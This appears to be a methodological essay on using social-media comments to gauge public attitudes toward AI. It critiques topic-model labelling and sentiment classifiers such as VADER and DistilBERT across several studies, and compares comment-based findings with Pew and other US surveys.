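The topics can also change with the choice of posts. When Yüce and colleagues removed the irrelevant posts and fitted 18 topics again, the average overlap with the old topics was 0.31. The topic about AI detectors and false accusations stayed nearly the same (overlap 0.79), but three small topics disappeared, including one about AI taking people's jobs. Small topics are especially suspect because a slightly different corpus might not produce them.

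Topic diversity shows whether the topics repeat each other. With N top words for each of k topics,

diversity = number of different top words / (k × N)

The seven published TikTok topics list 11 words each, and 66 of the 77 words are distinct, a diversity of 0.86. "Cute", "hate" and "crazy" are among the words that occur in two topics. Diversity usually falls as k rises, because the model starts to split one subject across several topics. It fell from 0.90 with 10 topics to 0.78 with 50 for NMF on the philosophy articles. Researchers can treat such a fall as a sign that k is too high, but high diversity does not show that the topics make sense.

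Prouteau and colleagues also tested whether people can tell topics apart. They chose topics that were hard to distinguish, showed five other students eight words, and asked whether the words came from one topic or two. The results roughly followed the diversity scores, but the students often disagreed (kappa 0.27). For the TikTok study, a simpler test would be to ask a few regular TikTok users to find intruders in each topic at several values of k, which would take an afternoon.

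Hand-sorted comments can help researchers choose between topic models, and they also provide a more direct check on the number of topics, k. Researchers who use one sample to choose k need another to measure how good the final topics are, because the best k on one sample may partly reflect chance. Yüce and colleagues had two people review the topics that LDA had assigned to 583 posts and correct them where necessary. Seeing those topics may have made the two people agree with the model more than if they had sorted the posts from scratch.

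Even so, the two readers chose the same topic for only 43% of the posts (kappa 0.38). Many disagreements were between neighbouring topics, such as teachers catching cheats and students describing their own cases. When Yüce and colleagues grouped the topics into five clusters, agreement rose to 62% (kappa 0.53), so they based their main conclusions on the clusters. Other researchers can do the same. If readers cannot reliably distinguish two topics, a paper should not compare their percentages.

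Researchers can also publish results for several values of k, as they might with several classifiers. Wang and colleagues could have reported results for 8, 14 and 25 topics. Their published figure of 7.65% for comments about theft would be fairly convincing if the share stayed between 6% and 9%, but would mostly reflect the choice of k if it ranged from 3% to 15%. Prouteau and colleagues recommend choosing k to suit the purpose of the study. A few broad topics may be enough to show what people discuss, but a study of one specific complaint needs enough topics for that complaint to have its own.

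### What the keywords of "Scary and Disturbing" suggest

A stable and coherent topic can still have the wrong name. The topic "Scary and Disturbing" has a share of 8.53%, and its keywords are "dark", "scary", "souls", "minecraft", "wars", "hand", "terraria", "style", "fortnite", "potter" and "art". Wang and colleagues interpret it as fear and discomfort at eerie or unnatural pictures, taking "dark" as a sign of gloomy images, and "potter" and "hand" as signs of people with strange limbs or postures.

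Most of these words look like names. Minecraft, Terraria, Fortnite and Dark Souls are video games, and "wars" and "potter" probably come from Star Wars and Harry Potter. Commenters may have been naming what they saw in a picture, or asking the creator to do their favourite game next. "Scary" is the only keyword that clearly fits the published label, although fans of a horror game might use it as praise. "Dark" could also come from comments about dark skin, like the one Wang and colleagues quote under this topic.

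This topic might easily pass an intrusion test, because anyone who plays games would spot "theft" as the intruder among "minecraft", "terraria", "fortnite" and "souls". But those four words belong together because they refer to video games, which has nothing to do with fear. Coherence and intrusion tests measure only whether a topic's words fit together, so neither can catch a wrong label.

"Failure to Meet Expectations" has a similar problem. Its keywords include "emotional", "damage", "hear" and "remix". Wang and colleagues describe it as disappointment with, among other things, a lack of emotional expression. But "emotional damage" is a comedy catchphrase that spread widely on TikTok, and "hear" and "remix" suggest that some viewers were commenting on the music. The comment about the two characters whom the AI "did dirty" does express disappointment, but one quotation cannot show what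 most comments in the topic are about.

Automated messages can also form topics. Liu and colleagues found 16 topics in the Reddit comments they kept, and five of them, with a combined share of 18.6%, consisted of notices from moderation bots. From keywords such as "bot", "moderators" and "concerns", a reader could mistake these topics for public worry about how platforms control AI content. Reading a few of the comments would prevent that mistake.

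### Reading a random sample from every topic

Doogan and Buntine argue that researchers should check whether a topic's top documents belong together, and *ProxAnn* (2025) takes up their argument. Top documents are the texts in which the topic is strongest, so they are useful for choosing its name. But the rest of the topic may be much more mixed, so to check a percentage reported for the topic, researchers need a random sample of all its comments.

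In Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi's study of AI romance, three people independently read posts from each topic and proposed names. They agreed closely on the main theme (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also found that one cluster of 91 posts had no common theme, and the researchers excluded it even though it came from the model with the best coherence. However, they read only 10% of each topic, up to 30 posts, so the name of the smallest topic, which had 29 posts, is based on about three of them.

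For the TikTok study, two regular TikTok users could read 100 random comments from "Scary and Disturbing" without knowing the topic's name. For each comment, they would record whether the writer finds the picture frightening, whether the comment names a game or film, and whether it expresses dislike at all. If 20 of the 100 expressed fear, the estimated share would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. If the topic's 8.53% refers to comments, the topic contains about 1,630 comments, of which about 325 would express fear, or 1.7% of all the "negative" comments.

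The readers would also need a sample from the other topics, because some viewers may have expressed fear in words that NMF assigned to those topics. If 3% of the remaining 17,440 or so comments express fear, that adds about 520, for a total of about 850, or 4.4% of the negative comments. Most of these would be outside the fear topic.

A second test would check whether people can tell the topics apart by name. Researchers could shuffle 20 comments from each of the seven published topics and ask someone to sort them using only the names. Guessing would place about 14% correctly. If the sorter did little better than that on "Hyperrealistic Quality" and "Appalling Superiority", the two topics should probably share a name. The sorter should be someone who did not help choose the names, since the researchers already know what they expected to find.

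Reading 50 comments from each of the 14 topics would mean reading 700 comments. At the speed and pay of the readers in the multilingual study of rumours, two people would need about 31 hours, at a cost of roughly $620. They could also mark comments that are not negative, such as slang praise that the sentiment classifier misread. If most of the comments in "Scary and Disturbing" turned out to be requests for more Minecraft pictures, the topic would be evidence that some viewers liked AI paintings.

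## Do comment studies agree with one another and with surveys?

Four recent studies of comments about AI got different results, though studies of the same subject on similar platforms should give similar results if comments are a good measure of public attitudes. *Understanding Public Perceptions of Generative AI* (Tu and Zhao, 2026) found mostly positive sentiment in more than 65,000 YouTube comments. Tu and Zhao also published percentages in 2025 for about 67,000 YouTube comments, almost certainly from the same project. *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou, 2025) found mostly negative sentiment, also on YouTube. *AI in the Public Eye* (Appiah and Htait, 2025) combined three platforms and got a negative result, while *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (Katta, 2025) got a positive one.

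The last column of the table leaves out neutral comments and gives the negative share of the rest.

| Study | Source and period | Size | Classifier | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Negative share of non-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and Zhao, percentages from 2025 | YouTube | about 67,000 | VADER | 46.9% | 27.5% | 25.6% | 35% |
| Katta | Reddit, mostly 2024 and early 2025 | 10,733 | VADER | 54% | 20.2% | 25.8% | 32% |
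| Mahmoud and colleagues | YouTube, December 2022 to February 2024 | 21,817 | DistilBERT | 28% | 2% | 70% | 71% |
| Appiah and Htait | Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, 2017 to 2024 | 133,004 | RoBERTa | 14.6% | 39.3% | 46.1% | 76% |

The two studies that used VADER, a word list, found that about a third of non-neutral comments were negative, while the two that used fine-tuned language models found that about three quarters were. Four studies are too few to prove that the classifier caused the difference, but there are good reasons to suspect it did.

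### What the classifiers do with comments about AI

VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a comment and converts the sum x to a score between −1 and 1:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

Researchers usually count a VADER score of 0.05 or more as positive. VADER's list rates "like" at +1.5 and "intelligence" at +2.1, so the made-up comment "I feel like artificial intelligence will replace us all" has a sum of 3.6 and a score of 0.68, which is clearly positive. These ratings raise the score of any comment that spells out "artificial intelligence" or uses "like" to mean "such as". "Like" was among the most common words in Katta's Reddit comments, which Katta took as a sign that most users were optimistic.

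Katta tested VADER on a set of texts with human labels, and it was right 97.7% of the time. The next best program, a support vector machine, scored 72.2%. VADER's score is hard to believe for a word list, since the two trained readers who labelled tone for Bestvater and Monroe agreed on only 81% of tweets. One possible explanation is that the labels in Katta's test set originally came from a similar word list.

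DistilBERT probably errs the other way. Mahmoud and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that people had labelled only positive or negative. The 2% of comments labelled neutral are presumably those where the model had low confidence. It had to label the rest positive or negative, including questions and statements of fact. One commenter asked how people would earn an income if AI replaced 40% of the workforce. A model trained on film reviews may well label that negative, though it could come from somebody who uses ChatGPT every day and wants a better welfare system.

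Appiah and Htait used a sentiment model that was trained on tweets and has a neutral label. *AI in the Public Eye* (Appiah and Htait, 2024), a poster about the study, identifies the model as twitter-roberta-base-sentiment-latest. It labeled 39% of posts neutral, yet it still labeled three posts negative for every one it labeled positive. The lack of a neutral option can therefore explain only part of the negative results.

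### The choice of videos and dates

The studies also drew comments from different kinds of discussion. Mahmoud and colleagues chose 44 popular videos, mostly from news organisations and other established channels, including interviews with people such as Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers. Comments on such a video are partly reactions to the warning. One video had 6,958 comments, about 15% of the total for the 44 videos. Katta's Reddit threads were largely about running language models on one's own computer, with topics such as graphics cards and memory. People who do that for fun are likely to be enthusiasts.

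Mahmoud and colleagues also treated comments shorter than 50 characters as meaningless and deleted them, which removed about a third of the collection. That rule would have deleted "This looks so gorgeous! Shame it's AI Art tho", which has 45 characters. It would also have deleted short praise such as "amazing", so it may have made the remaining comments more negative.

Results also depend on when comments are sampled. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the negative share was 42.9% in January 2023 and 73.4% in March 2023, so two teams that each sampled one of these months would have reported opposite moods. The January figure is somewhat puzzling, because they write that positive sentiment started at 40% in December 2022 and steadily declined. With 42.9% negative and at most 2.4% neutral, January must have been at least 54.7% positive. A small number of comments that month could explain the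 jump in positive sentiment.

### Scoring the same comments twice

Researchers can separate these causes by running every classifier on every corpus. In the table below, the 70% and the 26% are the negative shares published by Mahmoud and colleagues and by Katta. The other two figures are made up.

| | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments under news videos | 38% | 70% |
| Reddit comments about language models | 26% | 55% |

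The published results differ by 44 points. If the made-up figures were right, switching classifiers would account for about 30 of those points (32 on YouTube and 29 on Reddit), and switching to the other set of comments would account for about 14. Both classifiers could be wrong, but hand labels for 200 random comments from each corpus would then show which was closer to the truth.

None of the four studies reports such a comparison in full. Katta compared the accuracy of six programs but gives the shares of positive and negative comments only for VADER. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest by running a second model, which labels emotions, on the same comments. It found joy in 28% of them, the same as DistilBERT's positive share. It found anger, disgust, sadness or fear in 58.5%, almost 12 points below DistilBERT's negative share of 70%, and put the remaining 13.6% in other categories.

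Without such checks, reviewers can mistake differences between classifiers for differences between people. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that whether attitudes to AI are positive or negative depends on the context. That is probably true, but some of the variation between studies may come from their classifiers. The review also cites Wang and colleagues' TikTok study as finding that people felt negatively about AI art. They did explain the reasons for negative comments, but the average comment under AI paintings was positive.

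### What Americans tell pollsters

Surveys are much more consistent. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent high-quality surveys because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Wording affected the results, especially when people could choose a middle answer, but all five surveys found more Americans with a negative view of AI than a positive one.

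The longest survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the results of five earlier surveys.

| Date | More excited | Equally excited and concerned | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
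| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release and has barely changed since. The 2021 question described AI in slightly different words, so the first row is less comparable with the others.

Other polls from autumn 2026 asked about specific fears. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI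 might threaten human survival, and that more people expected harm than good from AI in their daily lives.

These answers look gloomier in isolation than they are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found both hope and worry. It also found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. A sample of comments that leans toward one party could therefore mislead even if every comment were labelled correctly.

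### Comments and surveys from the same years

To compare posts with surveys, it helps to drop the middle category from both, because a neutral comment and an undecided person are different things. In June 2026, 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, so 85% of those who took a side were negative.

In three other collections of posts, favourable posts outnumbered unfavourable ones. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, 31% of tweets about ChatGPT from its first nine weeks were positive and 18% were negative. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes a study of more than 230,000 posts from 39 Reddit forums about AI, in which 31% of posts expressed trust, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. *Memes > Doom*, a 2026 blog post, covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos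 from that year, labelled by LLMs. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one.

| Posts | Negative share of those taking a side | Nearest Pew survey | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about ChatGPT, November 2022 to February 2023 | 37% | December 2022 | 72% |
| YouTube comments (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 71% | August 2023 | 84% |
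| Reddit comments (Katta) | 32% | August 2024 | 82% |
| Posts in AI forums (Drexel University) | 46% | August 2024 | 82% |
| TikTok and YouTube videos (*Memes > Doom*) | 25% | June 2026 | 85% |

The posts were friendlier to AI than American adults in every row, and in four of the five the difference was more than 30 points. People who join a forum about AI or make videos with it are mostly people who use it, and this seems to have outweighed the fact that people with a complaint often have more reason to write. Researchers therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that comments exaggerate hostility and subtracting a little.

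Some of the gap arises because tweets and surveys measure different attitudes. A person who enjoys ChatGPT but worries about what AI will do to the country could post a tweet about a funny poem that counts as positive, then give Pew an answer that counts as concerned. The tweets also came from all over the world, while Pew surveys only Americans. The Drexel team found more distrust than trust in posts by people it classified as members of the general public, which is closer to the poll results, but more trust than distrust in posts by software developers and business leaders.

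The ratio in *Memes > Doom* depends heavily on what counts as embracing AI. Memes and special effects, such as dancing animals, are the largest category on that side, at 43%, but someone who posts a dancing panda may have no opinion on AI. The blog weights its topics by views, but if this category also made up 43% of the embracing videos, leaving it out would cut the ratio from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. The videos also came from searches for words linked to positive or negative views of AI, so the choice of words may have affected the ratio. One reader of the post objected that a video with two million views and a comment section full of "AI slop" still counts as embracing AI.

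Posts and surveys also rank the issues differently. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among the videos that resisted AI, however, jobs accounted for only 13%, compared with 22% for creative theft. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similar catastrophe, accounted for 8% of the resisting videos, or roughly 2% of all the videos that took a side, although 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival. Polls measure how many people share a worry when asked about it, not how often they choose to post about it. Painters, for example, may post about theft far more often than office workers post about jobs they have not lost.

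### The same people's tweets and survey answers

All these comparisons involve different people. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing people's tweets with their own survey answers. The study covered Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and Covid-19 vaccines, not AI, but its method is the most direct test of whether people's posts show their opinions.

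The survey began in April 2020 and questioned about 20,000 Americans in each wave. At the end, respondents could give their Twitter name, and about 14% did. Of the 15,160 valid accounts, just over half had ever tweeted. The researchers grouped people who had posted relevant tweets by their survey answers and by how often they tweeted, then drew up to 40 people from each group and one tweet from each person per subject. This gave 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Five of the researchers labelled the tweets. For each tweet, two of them judged whether its author was for, against or neutral, and a third settled any disagreement. The test used no classifier, so its errors are those that remain even when people read every tweet carefully.

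Joseph and colleagues then treated the survey answers as the truth. Recall was high for people who said in the survey that they supported masks, vaccines or lockdowns, or opposed lockdowns or Trump, because the readers almost always inferred the same position from the tweet. Recall was close to zero on all four subjects for people who had given neutral answers. The readers almost never confidently identified a neutral author, and they mostly used the neutral label for tweets that gave no clue to an opinion.

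The readers' precision varied by position. Among people who did not give a neutral survey answer, those the readers judged from a tweet to support vaccines or masks reported the opposite position about 30% of the time, and those judged to oppose Trump did so about 25% of the time. When the readers judged someone to be for Trump or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns, that person's survey answer matched more than 90% of the time.

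These error shares would be smaller in an ordinary sample of tweets. Joseph and colleagues deliberately drew similar numbers of supporters and opponents, but in their survey 43% of people were clearly for vaccines and 14% clearly against. If readers recognise nearly all supporters and the two groups are equal in size, a precision of 70% means they mistake about 43% of opponents for supporters. With the survey's mix, precision would be

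43 / (43 + 0.43 × 14) = 88%

The total would look better, but the readers would still misjudge the same large share of opponents.

Joseph and colleagues give three reasons for the mismatch, one of which is that people changed their minds over time. Most vaccine tweets were about people getting their own injection, and some of those people had said in the survey months earlier that they never would. But changed minds explain only part of the mismatch, because people's answers in two waves of the survey matched each other more often than their tweets matched their answers, even when the gap in time was the same.

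Another reason is that a survey and a tweet can measure different things. In the survey, a person's position on lockdowns came from four questions about separate measures, such as closing restaurants. About 6% of the lockdown tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported lockdowns. In 61% of lockdown tweets neither reader was very confident, and agreement between them was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect. The same problem applies to AI, which affects work, school, art and privacy in different ways, so a complaint about one of them is weak evidence of a person's position on AI as a whole.

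The third reason is error by readers and respondents. Some respondents may have given a wrong Twitter name or answered carelessly, and readers struggled with tweets such as a shared advertisement for a friend's homemade masks. Definitions also contributed, because Joseph and colleagues counted people who were "somewhat likely" to get vaccinated as neutral. This put 44% of respondents in that group, and many of them might have called themselves supporters.

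The result for neutral people matters most for AI, because 37% of Americans told Pew in 2026 that they were equally concerned and excited. If these people write little, or write only on days when one feeling is stronger, comment studies will miss the second-largest group, after the worried. The result also means that although Appiah and Htait labelled 39% of posts neutral, the share of people posting who were undecided may be different.

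### Can posts track the polls over time?

Even if posts give the wrong level of public support, they might still show when it rises or falls. Researchers took this possibility seriously after *From Tweets to Polls* (2010), by Brendan O'Connor and three colleagues, compared about a billion tweets from 2008 and 2009 with polls. They calculated the daily ratio of positive to negative words in tweets on a subject and smoothed it over several weeks. The smoothed ratio correlated with polls at up to 0.8 in some cases, for example on consumer confidence, but it did not follow the polls for the 2008 presidential election.

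Frederick Conrad and five colleagues later extended the comparison between consumer confidence and tweets containing the word "jobs", and found that the relationship weakened in the years that followed. Joseph and colleagues write that much of the later research describes how hard it is to link the two kinds of data. They draw the general conclusion that posts and polls are both useful, but in different ways, citing work by Josh Pasek and others on election campaigns.

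A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence that two series agree if both have a trend. Across Pew's six surveys, the share of Americans who are concerned correlates at about 0.80 with the calendar date. Anything that has grown steadily since 2021, such as the number of electric cars, would therefore correlate with it about as strongly. With only two points in time, any two series that both rise correlate perfectly. The negative share of Reddit comments about OpenAI and Pew's share of concerned adults both rose between late 2022 and 2025, but this alone is hardly evidence that Reddit comments track public opinion.

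A stricter test is whether comments and surveys change together. Concern in Pew's surveys rose sharply before August 2023 and then stayed within two points for three years. A comment series that follows public opinion should show the same pattern, and one that keeps climbing after 2023 is measuring something else, such as new users or a series of unpopular products. To run this test properly, researchers would need polls more often than once a year, and they should fix the search terms, the classifier and the amount of smoothing in advance.

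Joseph and colleagues doubt that Twitter is a good place to observe people changing their minds. They surveyed people who were still undecided, but most of them tweeted later, when the subject was in the news and they had settled on a view. If the same is true of AI, posts would mostly have missed the months in which millions of Americans moved from mixed feelings to concern.

### A questionnaire beside 595,403 Chinese posts

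The most thorough attempt to combine survey and social-media data on AI is *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (November 2026), which used a questionnaire and posts from the platform Weibo. The team wrote 14 questions about trust, tried them on 127 people, and interviewed 68 students and teachers at a high school to learn what they meant by trust. It then surveyed 934 adults in December 2025 and kept the ten questions that worked best.

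The answers fell into three groups: instrumental trust (whether AI tools are capable and reliable), relational trust (whether they seem caring and socially skilled), and transparency, with statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs."

The Weibo posts date from January 2023 to September 2024. Several filters left about a quarter of them, all about the social effects of AI. Work and productivity was the largest topic, in 37% of posts. Posts on misinformation and deepfakes were 83% negative, and posts on privacy were 64% negative. Emotional interaction with AI was a smaller topic, and 27% of its posts were positive.

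The two sources overlap only partly. Both dealt at length with whether AI works and whether people can check its answers. But four of the ten survey questions are about warmth and care, which few posts discussed, while privacy, copyright and responsibility came up often on Weibo and in the interviews but are missing from the final questionnaire. These differences are not necessarily a fault of either source, since a person can be angry that image generators copied artists' work and still trust a chatbot to summarise a report.

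The study could not test whether posts predict survey answers, because the posts came from other people and ended more than a year before the survey. The survey's respondents were 29 years old on average and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, so they do not represent the Chinese public. The transparency questions are also odd measures of trust, since somebody who distrusts AI completely can strongly agree that explanations would help. On the five-point scale, a person who answers 5 to these questions and 1 to everything else gets an overall score of (1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.3, higher than a person who answers 2 throughout.

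The Weibo data were most informative about change. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the share of posts about work fell by about eight percentage points, while the share about education rose by almost seven and emotional interaction by four. Attitudes within topics hardly changed. With the mix of topics and search terms held constant, the negative share rose by 0.3 points (confidence interval −1.8 to 2.5).

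A change in the mix of topics can mislead, just as a change in the mix of commenters can. In late August 2024, for example, there was a wave of posts about deepfakes. If deepfakes normally make up 13% of posts, and 83% of deepfake posts and 25% of other posts are negative, the overall negative share is 32.5% (0.13 × 83% + 0.87 × 25%). If those rates stay the same but a scandal pushes deepfakes to 30% of posts, the overall negative share rises to 42.4%. A survey that asked the same question before and after the scandal might find no change.

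### Public debate instead of public opinion

Some researchers answer all these objections by changing what they claim to measure. In *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, Shekhar and Mabaso (2026) studied 8,757 comments under a television report about people who fall in love with AI companions. They call comments a record of public discourse (how people argue about a subject in one place), not of public opinion (how views are spread across a population). They agree that comment sections are a poor way to estimate public opinion, because commenters select themselves and react to the comments already there.

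This reply is sound, and it points to things that surveys miss. Shekhar and Mabaso closely read 527 high-engagement comments and found people arguing over whether love for a machine is real, whether society is to blame for loneliness, and whether companies profit from what lonely users confide. A pollster who had not thought of the last question would not have asked it. Public arguments can also affect how people behave. Someone who reads hundreds of comments calling users of AI companions delusional may keep their own use secret, however common that view is in the population.

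Researchers who accept this reply, however, have to give up most of their percentages. One comment is enough to show that an argument exists, and a close reading can show how it works. But a claim that the debate on YouTube is mostly hostile needs a fair sample of YouTube and a reliable classifier, and 8,757 comments under one video from one broadcaster cannot support it. Choosing comments with high engagement also favours views that other viewers liked or wanted to dispute.

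Many papers go back and forth between describing online discourse and describing public opinion. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their work as a study of discourse but put "the Public's Beliefs" in the title. Drexel's account of the Reddit study suggests that the public is divided over whether to trust AI, although the posts came from forums about AI.

*Memes > Doom* also defends social media as a leading indicator of views that later appear in polls. The evidence so far is not encouraging, though it comes from a single case. Tweets about ChatGPT in its first nine weeks were more often positive than negative, but over the following months concern in Pew's survey rose from 38% to 52%. The videos of 2026 offer a clearer test. If they lead opinion, the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned should start to rise from the 9% that Pew found in June 2026.
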